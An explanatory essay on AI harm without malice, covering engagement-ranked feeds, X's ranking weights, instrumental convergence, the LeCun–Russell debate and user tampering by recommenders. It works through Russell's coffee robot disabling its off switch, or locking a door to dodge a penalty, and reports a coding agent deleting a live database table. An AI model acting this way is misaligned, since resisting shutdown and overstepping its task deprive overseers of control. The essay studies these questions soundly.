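# Can an algorithm that intends no harm do serious harm? Intent, capability and understanding in AI risk

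## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are often about intent. Some people think a computer program cannot be dangerous in any deep sense, because it has no wish to hurt anyone. Others answer that it can do serious damage without any such wish. Their usual example is the social media feed, the stream of posts or videos that Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter) selects for each user. Companies build feeds to hold people's attention, and critics blame the feeds for loneliness, misinformation and political polarisation that nobody set out to produce.

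### The objection and the reply

In its strongest form, the objection is that a program with no concept of harm cannot want to cause it, and that anyone who calls such a program dangerous is imagining a human villain in the code. A feed scores candidate posts and puts the highest-scoring first. Nothing in that procedure represents a person's health, friendships or grasp of the truth, so, the argument goes, nothing in it can represent damage to them.

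James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues in an article for CEPA's online journal that machines have instructions but no intent. Intent would mean a machine deciding independently to act in its own interests, and in his view this has not happened. No one says that a Tesla "went rogue" when it fails to recognise a stop sign. Lewis thinks such language also does practical harm, because it shifts blame from the person who wrote the code to the tool and misdirects policymakers.

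The 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* is a good example for the objector. Its dramatised scenes present the feed's algorithms as three men, all played by one actor, who discuss whether to "nudge" the user. Irina Raicu, who directs a programme on internet ethics at Santa Clara University, called this perhaps the film-makers' most egregious choice in *The Social Dilemma Is a Half Missed Opportunity*. She accepts much of the film's case against the platforms, but objects that these scenes contradict the film's own experts, who explain that algorithms can have terrible outcomes without ill intent. Facebook defended itself in *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), writing that talk of "mad" algorithms suits conspiracy documentaries and that the film had found a convenient scapegoat for difficult social problems. It also denied that its feed teams work to increase the time people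 spend, and cited a 2018 change that reduced use by 50 million hours a day.

The reply to the objection is that harm depends on what a system does to people, and a system can affect people greatly without having any concept of them. If a program raises one number by whatever method works, and some of those methods affect people's sleep or temper, its lack of hostile intent protects no one. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, compares such systems to the fairy-tale genie who grants wishes as spoken and never as meant. The genie takes the words literally and bears no malice. The commentary counts a stock market crash that trading algorithms triggered and YouTube's promotion of misinformation among harms of this kind, though it asserts these examples without arguing for them.

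The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Lewis grants that self-driving cars run over pedestrians and that badly written instructions cause errors, and he calls this an engineering problem. But a feed that keeps someone awake until three in the morning may be following its instructions perfectly, with no faulty code to correct. Lewis could answer that the instructions were, in his phrase, "not fully thought through". That may be right, but then the fault is in the choice of goal, and a search for programming mistakes will not find it.

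### How a feed ranks posts

An objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase, such as clicks or minutes watched. To optimise an objective is to search for whatever makes it as large as possible.

Training is one way to do this. Engineers start with a model, which is a formula with very many adjustable settings, and give it past cases, such as posts and records of who clicked on them. The model produces a guess, and a program measures the error and adjusts each setting slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the guesses become good. The engineers never specify why people click, and they can't simply read the reason off the model's settings.

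An attention-maximising feed is a recommender system that ranks content by predicted engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines engagement as any score based only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, such as likes, comments and time spent watching. Companies mainly want advertising revenue and returning users, but they have no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment affects those goals. Clicks and comments are available immediately for every post, so companies use engagement as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what they want. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by engagement, though the full formula often has hundreds of other terms.

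The choice of proxy matters. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread. It then switched to expected watch time. Facebook's 2018 change, which reduced viewing time by 50 million hours a day, ranked posts by "meaningful social interactions". The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes that measure as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, so Facebook had replaced one measure of engagement with another.

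X has published much of its ranking code, so the arithmetic is open to inspection. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version of 2023. For each visit the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts that the user follows. A neural network then predicts, for the leading candidates, how probable it is that this user will reply, retweet, like and so on. The score is a weighted sum:

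S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5.

Suppose X scores two invented posts by multiplying the chance of a reply by 13.5, of a retweet by 1 and of a like by 0.5, then adding the results. A holiday photograph has a 2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a retweet and a 30% chance of a like, so it scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.47. A provocative remark about politics has a 5% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 5% chance of a like, so it scores 0.71 and ranks above the photograph. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the photograph now scores 0.30 and ranks just above the remark, which scores about 0.29.

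The users in this example have not changed. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts the model can get right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. The neural network learns only to forecast well. The system favours whatever gets attention because of the weights and the sorting, both of which people chose.

The objector's claim that a feed contains nothing about harm is not quite right. In the notes to its code release of May 2026, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including blocking or muting the author and reporting the post, which have negative weights. A later filter removes spam, violence and gore. But a block or a report is only a user's reaction, so the formula can't distinguish someone who reads infuriating posts for two hours and reports none of them from a satisfied user.

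Some evidence suggests a gap between what users react to and what is in their interest. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of nineteen, and compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the feed the algorithm selects. Posts at odds with the user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm's score counts those replies. The study shows a mismatch with the values people report, but it doesn't prove that the mismatch harms them.

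### Five kinds of harm

Wanting a result is different from knowing that it will come. The table lists five cases that people ordinarily don't distinguish when they talk about "meaning no harm".

| Kind of harm | Everyday example | What the actor wants | What the actor knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm wanted for itself (malice) | A man slashes his neighbour's tyres out of spite | The damage | That the tyres will be ruined |
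| Harm as a means | A robber knocks down a guard to reach a safe | The money | That the guard will be hurt, and that this clears the way |
| Foreseen side effect | A road crew drills at dawn to finish on time | A finished road | That the street will lose sleep |
| Unforeseen side effect | A gardener plants a tree whose roots crack a drain next door | Shade | Nothing about the drain |
| Harm by something that represents nothing | A landslide buries a house; a virus makes a family ill | Nothing | Nothing |

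A side effect is a result that does not help the actor reach the goal. Waking the street is a side effect of the road crew's work, because the crew would finish just as soon if everyone slept through the noise. The robber needs the guard out of the way, so removing the guard is not a side effect. The same test for a feed is whether it would meet its objective less well if the harm went away.

Li and Gao found that tweets linking to low-credibility websites draw more of their engagement from one-click reactions. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies averaged 33.0% of a low-credibility tweet's replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46.4% for a high-credibility tweet. X's formula has no term for credibility, but it adds all the reactions together, so many retweets can make up for few replies. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking in a simulation fitted to tweets from the 2024 US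 election. When they scaled down the score of any tweet with few predicted replies and quotes, low-credibility tweets lost exposure and overall engagement did not fall. If the real platform behaves like the simulation, the extra reach of those tweets was a side effect in the strict sense that the objective did not require it.

Moral philosophy and law both give weight to these differences. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical, cites the doctrine of double effect, under which it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. In law, intent separates murder from manslaughter. These rules determine how much to blame someone for an injury, but they do not change how severe the injury is.

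When people say that a feed has "no intention to harm", they rule out only spite and may have any of the other four cases in mind. The harm may serve some other goal, as when the robber injures a guard he has nothing against. The people in charge may know of the harm and tolerate it. Perhaps nobody foresaw it, or there may be nothing present that could foresee or want anything. These cases call for quite different precautions, because something that pursues a goal, like the robber, will look for a way around an obstacle, while a process without goals, like a landslide, will not.

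A stricter sense of "intend" is also common, and more useful. In this sense, to intend a result is to act in order to bring it about, either as an end or as a means. The robber then does intend the injury, and "no intention to harm" covers three cases instead of four. Computer scientists and lawyers have worked out formal tests along these lines. The meaning of related words such as "manipulation" is less settled. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* defends an "intention-free" account of manipulation, on which Instagram's recommendations could count as manipulative if they tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making. The paper adds a further condition, because without one the account would also apply to people who have plainly manipulated nobody.

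It also matters whose intention we mean. A feed's ranking code may have no concept of harm while the people who run it know a good deal about it. Raicu quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who says in the film that the founders of some of the largest platforms knew they were exploiting weaknesses in human psychology. In his words, they "understood this consciously—and we did it anyway". *On AI, consciousness and intent*, a short personal essay, describes AI systems that "borrow the intents of humans", in this case the pursuit of profit. Lewis would agree that people remain responsible, but assigning blame to them doesn't settle how much damage the borrowed goal can do.

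### Capability, propensity and incentive

Capability means what a system can bring about, given its skills, access and scale. A feed has a narrow skill, since it only chooses which posts come first, but it does this for a very large number of people. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that over the next three months, these users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Ranking can evidently change how long people stay, but we would need other evidence to know whether it can change what they believe or want.

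Propensity means what a system tends to do when it is able to do several things. Two shop assistants with keys to the same till have the same capability to steal from it, but may differ greatly in their propensity to do so. Security analysts make a similar distinction when they rate a threat as capability multiplied by intent.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its score in training, whether or not the system ever learns it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender trained to maximise engagement. The recommender might do best by steering people into a long video series, because viewers who have put hours into a series tend to carry on even when they no longer enjoy it. If this strategy raises the score, training favours it even if no engineer has thought of it.

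A system may not act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that it may have too little data or training to find the behaviour, or may settle on another, tolerable way to score. Incentives also depend on capability, since a system that can barely affect people has little to gain from trying to change them. Time matters too, because no recommender can make someone an addict with a single video, but one that optimises over many steps has more room to shift a person's habits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases a well-known argument about feeds on this possibility. A system can also behave badly without any incentive to do so. For instance, a language model can pick up manipulative turns of phrase by imitating its training text.

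The video series is hard to place in the table of five cases, and much of the dispute comes from cases like it. The viewer's reluctance to abandon the series raises the score, so the harm works as a means, as it does for the robber. But the robber knows what he is doing, while in the video case there may be no one who does, either among the engineers or inside the program.

This leaves two questions. The first is whether the other four kinds of harm are enough to make concern about AI reasonable without malice. The second is whether a system can do serious harm without understanding its own effects, that is, without an internal model that predicts what its actions do to people and the world. These questions need separate answers. A man who sticks pins into a doll to hurt someone is malicious but has a false theory of what the pins do. A virus can spread through a city without any model of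 its effects.

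## Does an AI need malice to do serious harm?

People who dismiss the danger of AI because it bears no ill will rarely set out their argument in full. As premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. A machine is a serious danger of its own accord only if it wants to hurt or dominate people.
2. Such wants come from evolution, or from someone who deliberately builds them in. Intelligence alone does not produce them.
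3. AI systems did not evolve, and no sensible engineer would build such wants into them.
4. So an AI is not a serious danger of its own accord, however intelligent it becomes.

The argument's best-known defenders worry about AI weapons and lost jobs, but they deny that AI would turn on people of its own accord.

### Who has made the argument

In a well-known argument, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of robot uprisings confuse intelligence with motivation. He makes it in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In humans the two occur together because natural selection is competitive, and our ancestors used reasoning to beat rivals and gather resources. A designed system need not combine them. Pinker says it could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which happily barbecue themselves for people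 to eat.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, similarly argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* in September 2019 that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These animals do show that a capable mind can lack the drive to dominate, but they are a poor guide to a machine built to maximise a number, because they were not trained to do that.

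A more sweeping version of the argument is that AI has no goals of its own, hostile or otherwise. James Lewis remarked that machines have instructions but no intent, and some specialists in AI risk agree with him. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who were asked about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. A few of the experts objected to the idea of one risk, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". One attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another doubted that any tool yet released was advanced enough to create goals.

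It is hard to say how common this view was, because Saeri and colleagues give no count and the remark about imprinted values is quoted in an AI-written summary of the comments. The experts who rated this risk gave it, on average, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if present practices continue. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Specialists may overrate the risks they study. The definition the experts used also included bad behaviour that people introduce by mistake during design, so an expert could give a high rating without believing that AI has goals of its own.

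Another panel member replied that the denial reflected an inflexibly human-centred idea of agency. The expert gave the example of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, that had reportedly deleted a table from a company's live database. The expert supposed that the deletion was a step on a checklist the agent had drawn up for a larger task that a person had set. The expert wrote that this was "still an AI goal" and that it conflicted with a human one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also ascribes goals to systems based on their behaviour, even where nobody can establish exactly what a system is pursuing.

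In this sense, a goal is whatever a system's actions reliably tend towards. Lewis could accept this definition and still say that the machine has no wishes, but we could then infer little from its lack of wishes about what it will do.

### Machines that do what was asked

The usual reply to the no-malice argument is that a machine can be dangerous without wanting to hurt people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made this point in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Wiener was especially worried about speed, because a fast machine may finish its work before its operators have enough information to see that something has gone wrong.

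In a public question-and-answer session in 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that the real risk with AI was competence rather than malice. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may flood an anthill without hating ants. The flooding of the anthill is a foreseen side effect of the project, and the ants would be protected only if someone gave their lives some weight in the plan.

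In a 2003 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would turn everything within reach into paperclips or machines for making them. It would have reason to get rid of humans even without hating them, because their bodies contain usable atoms and they might switch it off. Bostrom uses the example to show how badly a harmless-sounding goal could turn out if it were an AI's only goal, and does not predict that anyone will build this machine.

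The example rests on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Pinker, Zador and LeCun believe nearly the same thing. Pinker writes that being smart is different from wanting something, and Zador and LeCun write that intelligence supplies the means and never the goal. They conclude that a clever machine need not have bad goals. Bostrom adds that it need not have good ones either, and that a neutral goal may be enough to cause a disaster.

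One objection to Bostrom is that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that philosophers dispute whether intelligent creatures would converge on the same moral insights. Even a machine that recognised those insights might not act on them. The paper concludes that conflict between a superintelligence's goals and ours "remains uncertain".

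Pinker also argues that the paperclip story is self-refuting. He says it requires people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires an AI that can transmute elements but makes basic mistakes about what its instructions mean. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to understand a speaker's intention in context, so a truly intelligent machine would not misread the request.

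Pinker is right that a machine that lifts the head waiter over its shoulder when told to "grab the waiter" is stupid, and that better machines make fewer mistakes of that sort. But the rest of his answer holds only if understanding a wish brings a motive to satisfy it, and his own argument that beliefs and desires are separate counts against that. A confidence trickster understands what his victim wants and uses that knowledge to cheat him. A machine might understand what its makers meant and still act on the objective they trained it for, if the two differ.

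In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed carefully. It would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win chess games. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone specifically counteracts it, not a feeling or urge. He also thought such a robot would protect its goal from being changed, since it would win fewer chess games if it had a different goal.

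Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some means, such as staying in existence and having more resources, would help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If that is true, we can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goal.

### The coffee robot

In a 2019 Facebook discussion under LeCun's post about the *Scientific American* article, Stuart Russell reduced the idea to a problem small enough to solve on paper. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person may switch it off before it arrives. Russell described this as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action has known odds of leading to each possible next state and the agent picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

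Let the reward for delivering the coffee be 1 and the chance of being switched off first be p. The robot can disable the switch, which costs it c in time and effort. Its expected scores are:

leave the switch alone: 1 − p

disable the switch: 1 − c

The robot expects a higher score from disabling its off switch when p, the chance that someone will switch it off, is greater than c, the penalty for disabling the switch. Suppose delivering the coffee scores 1 and the penalty is 0.01. If there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off, it expects 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. If the chance is one in a thousand, leaving the switch alone is better, with an expected score of 0.999. Russell's original example has no penalty, so any chance of being switched off is enough, and his robot presses a button that disables the human. The robot keeps itself on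 because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, and neither dislike of people nor love of life enters the calculation.

LeCun objected that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. That is correct for a single cup, but the robot loses more by being switched off during a longer task. Suppose it has N cups still to fetch and being switched off at the start would lose them all. Let p be the chance of being switched off and c be what the robot gives up by disabling the switch, measured in cups. The robot does better by disabling the switch when p × N is greater than c. With p = 0.001 and c = 0.01, it leaves the switch alone for one cup but disables it for a hundred.

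Zador found the solution unnatural. Attacking people is risky, he wrote, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and an omnipotent machine would have gentler options, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The risk of retaliation does mean that a weak robot would usually do better not to attack, but this deterrent weakens as the robot becomes more powerful. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

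The conclusion requires only a few assumptions. The robot must represent the switch, predict what happens if someone uses it, and choose actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. Its designer must have given it a reward that counts coffee but gives no weight to the person's safety or right to interrupt. The robot must also treat the objective as fixed and certainly correct.

Russell's remedy is to drop that last assumption. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to the person wanting the coffee, which would then be worth 1, and a 30% chance to the coffee doing harm, which would be worth −1. If the robot disables the switch and carries on, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, ignoring the effort of disabling it. If the robot leaves the switch alone, and the person uses it exactly when the coffee is unwanted, the harmful case counts as zero and the expected value is 0.7, so the robot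 has a reason to let itself be stopped. That reason weakens if the person uses the switch carelessly and disappears if the robot becomes certain about what the person wants.

### LeCun's answer

LeCun did not dispute Russell's arithmetic, but argued that it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them foolish objectives with no safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, so engineers fit brakes. His safeguards were extra terms in the objective, a way to add more as problems appear, and, if all else fails, a second machine built solely to neutralise the first. He also thought machines should be easier to correct than people, because we can change a machine's objective directly but can influence people only through education and laws.

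A safeguard term can stop the robot in the coffee example from disabling its switch. If disabling the switch carries a penalty h, the robot gains from it only when p is greater than c + h, and a penalty of 1 rules it out, since no probability exceeds 1. But the penalty applies only to the act the designer thought of. A robot that locks the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch has not disabled it and avoids the penalty. If locking the door lowers the robot's objective by less than p, locking it is now the best plan. Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that commercial pressure pushes companies to sell AI before they have got it right.

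The two men then argued about a real case, the social media feed. LeCun offered Facebook as an example of successful correction. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had dropped those objectives for being wrong after putting them into a system that connected with billions of people for hours every day. LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that bad side effects emerge with any technology and people then deal with them.

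LeCun's and Russell's readings both fit the facts they discussed, so their disagreement is about whether correction will come in time. LeCun accepted that people must be able to change objectives, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was badly designed, impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity. He wrote that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed. In his view, fossil-fuel companies had pursued a fixed objective, profit, had foreseen global warming decades ago, and had outmanoeuvred the attempts to stop them. The example shows that a group can know about a harm and fail to correct it because someone profits from the delay, but it doesn't show how likely this is with AI.

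Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that Zador and LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing such problems, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk with human survival at stake. Bengio himself worried that more capable agents can more easily exploit a flaw in their objective, and that each flaw then does more harm, which leaves less time to react.

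Human checks can also fail through carelessness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a case at Starbucks in South Korea, where a generative AI tool was allegedly asked for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan on a tumbler and produced an offensive one. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the offensive slogan later without submitting it for approval. The damage was minor compared with anything Russell had in mind, and the tool needed no intelligence to cause it. But the carelessness of the people running the approval process is a more ordinary failing than the stupidity LeCun thought so implausible.

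LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, he wrote, and the systems then carried out their task without further reference to the objective, so they could not depart from their original behaviour. Companies have since released agents that plan and act over many steps, so his description no longer fits AI in general, though it may still fit many recommender systems.

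### How much follows from an arbitrary goal?

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who has worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, writes in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides should instead have debated how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy in a particular environment, given some beliefs about the machine's objective. Russell had shown that disabling a human is optimal for one objective in one small world. His example disproves the claim that this can never happen, but it doesn't show how often it would.

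In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to examine whether rational choice would still favour some kinds of action over others if a machine's basic desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would, though the biases are modest. One is towards choices that leave less to chance. For instance, if a machine can have either of two outcomes for certain, tossing a coin between them can never beat taking the one it prefers. The others are towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave more options open later.

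An invented case illustrates the bias towards open options. A machine can stop now, which leads to one outcome, or continue and later choose among three others. If it ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is among the three in 75% of cases, so most random goals favour continuing. This seems to give the machine a reason to resist being switched off, but nothing in the calculation gives it a reason to take anything from anyone, since the three outcomes might be three ways of arranging the furniture. If continuing also required a hard struggle, fewer of the random goals would favour it. Gallow concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

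Other philosophers have questioned particular steps in Bostrom's argument. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that certain means would make many goals easier to achieve from the claim that intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue those means, which Bostrom's wording combines. More money would help with most people's plans, but many people do not spend their lives trying to get it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

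In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. They argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting the means to any goal it has. On this view, a chess robot that gives up the goal of playing chess has made no mistake. Omohundro could reply that a robot planning tomorrow's games has a reason to prevent the change, because it still has the goal today.

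These criticisms weaken the claim that almost any goal would lead a powerful machine into conflict with people. They weaken the coffee example less, because its goal is not random. People build machines for jobs that take time and resources, and a machine that is switched off halfway through most such jobs has failed. But training might produce goals that are safer than random ones, since engineers select for useful behaviour. How often a real system ends up with a dangerous combination depends on how people build and train it, so theorems about arbitrary goals can't settle the question.

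An AI doesn't need malice to do serious harm. But the coffee robot, like the robber who knocks down the guard, does intend what it does in the stricter sense, and it needs a plan in which the switch is an obstacle. Bengio has since proposed avoiding this kind of danger by building systems without goals. According to an account quoted on a personal blog, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias it in dangerous ways.

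A social media feed falls between Bengio's predictor and Russell's robot. It has an objective, since it ranks posts by its forecasts, but it may never compare possible futures or represent anyone as an obstacle. Russell's calculation does not apply to such a feed, so any harm it does must happen without planning.

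## How can a system that seeks only attention change its users?

A feed can change people without planning to. Someone who sees posts about a rail strike every morning for a month may start clicking on posts about strikes in general. This would be a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants or clicks on caused by what the system showed. Every feed probably causes some shifts, as newspapers and friends do. People disagree about whether the pursuit of clicks favours particular shifts, including ones that are bad for the user.

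### Russell's argument and a doubt about it

Stuart Russell argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. He thinks this works better than finding out what each user likes and showing more of it, because a feed can give predictable users items that they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. In his account, the algorithm learns to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its reward. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

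A feed can get more clicks from a user whose tastes are predictable, because it can show that user only the posts they are likely to click on. Suppose Ann clicks on half of the political posts and half of the sports posts she sees. Whichever topic the feed shows her, she clicks on half the posts. Ben clicks on 90% of political posts and 10% of sports posts. His average over the two topics is also 50%, but a feed that has data on his tastes can show him only politics and get clicks on 90% of its posts. Turning Ann into someone like Ben would therefore get the feed more clicks. Predictability alone is not enough, since a user who reliably ignores everything gives the feed no clicks.

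In 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing systems did. He argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be indistinguishable from noise. It would also be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguished changing what people want from telling them something new. A viewer who discovers a YouTube channel through her feed may click on its videos for months, but she may have wanted a channel like it all along.

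The noise is large. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the algorithm recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. These rates are low, according to the essay, because people are not very predictable. Suppose one kind of post raised a user's later click rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an experimenter would need to show about 160,000 posts to each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. Based on the essay's estimate of how many videos people see, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok would take more than two years to see about 160,000 posts.

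A system could hardly learn such an effect from one person's record. But a platform with millions of users displays that many posts very quickly, and a system that pools their records could find the effect. Freitas-Groff's point about noise therefore applies more strongly to a feed that learns how to change one particular person than to one that learns what tends to change people in general.

### Four routes to a changed user

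Russell describes an algorithm that learns to change people because changing them gets it more attention. A feed can also change its users in other ways, and an invented example with small numbers helps to distinguish the different ways this can happen.

A feed shows a user one post a day for three days, and its score is the number of clicks. A calm post gets a click with probability 0.5 and does not change the user. A heated post gets a click with probability 0.4 on the first day, but seeing it changes the user, so that heated posts get a click with probability 0.8 from then on. The last row of the table gives the figures for a heated post that is more popular from the start.

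| What the feed sends | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Heated posts that start at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Heated posts that start at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A planner is a system that chooses posts for their total score over all three days. If heated posts start at 0.4, it sends them, as in Russell's case, because they lose 0.1 of a click on the first day but gain 0.3 on each of the next two.

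A myopic ranker chooses each post only for its immediate score. If heated posts start at 0.4, it sends the calm post, which scores 0.5. This doesn't change the user, so the ranker makes the same choice on the second and third days. But if heated posts start at 0.6, it sends them, as the planner does, and changes the user by the same amount. The change is then a side effect, because the ranker scores posts only on today's clicks, and the change doesn't add to those.

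Product tests can have the same result as planning. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a feed to randomly chosen users and compares them with a control group. Suppose that one version happens to favour calm posts, another happens to favour heated posts, and neither takes account of anything beyond the current day. After one day, the calm version leads by 0.5 clicks to 0.4. After two days, the heated version leads by 1.2 total clicks to 1.0, so the company releases it. The engineers may never learn that it got more clicks by changing users.

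The length of the test matters at real companies too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, a six-month test is usually too slow, though platforms do run long ones for a few important decisions. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a long test can also provide evidence against a design that pesters people.

In other cases the people choosing between versions know what they are giving up. In early 2021 Facebook trained models to recognise posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker one.

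Finally, the people who make posts learn what the feed promotes. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020 the company cut that to 1.5 times but kept a high weight on comments, and divisive posts reliably get comments. The essay quotes a former social media producer describing the practice at Fox News: "We would intentionally post content that would be divisive". If enough creators do this, calm posts become scarce, and even a ranker that would have chosen a calm post has only heated ones to send. The creators understand what they are doing, but the ranking program doesn't need to predict how anyone will change.

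Freitas-Groff's doubt applies mainly to the planner. His remark that feeds gain more from showing people what they already like doesn't count against the myopic route, where users change as a side effect of seeing posts they already click on.

### A test for tampering

If a feed sends heated posts and its users grow angrier, we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether it sent the posts because they would make users angrier. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a way to tell. They consider recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward, including later reward.

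The analysis begins with a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. A square stands for a decision, a circle for something in the world that the decision may affect, and a diamond for a score. A solid arrow means that one thing influences another, and a dashed arrow points to a decision from the information the system has when it makes that decision.

In the diagram of a feed, the square represents the system's choice of today's post. One path leads from the post to the user's recorded clicks and then to the score, and this is the path designers want the system to use. Another leads from the post to the user's preferences, then to later clicks and a later score. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over anything on a path from its decision to its score, because it may be able to raise the score by changing that thing. The user's preferences lie on such a path,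 so the system has this incentive over them.

The diagram needs a separate circle for users' preferences because the system's records do not contain them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

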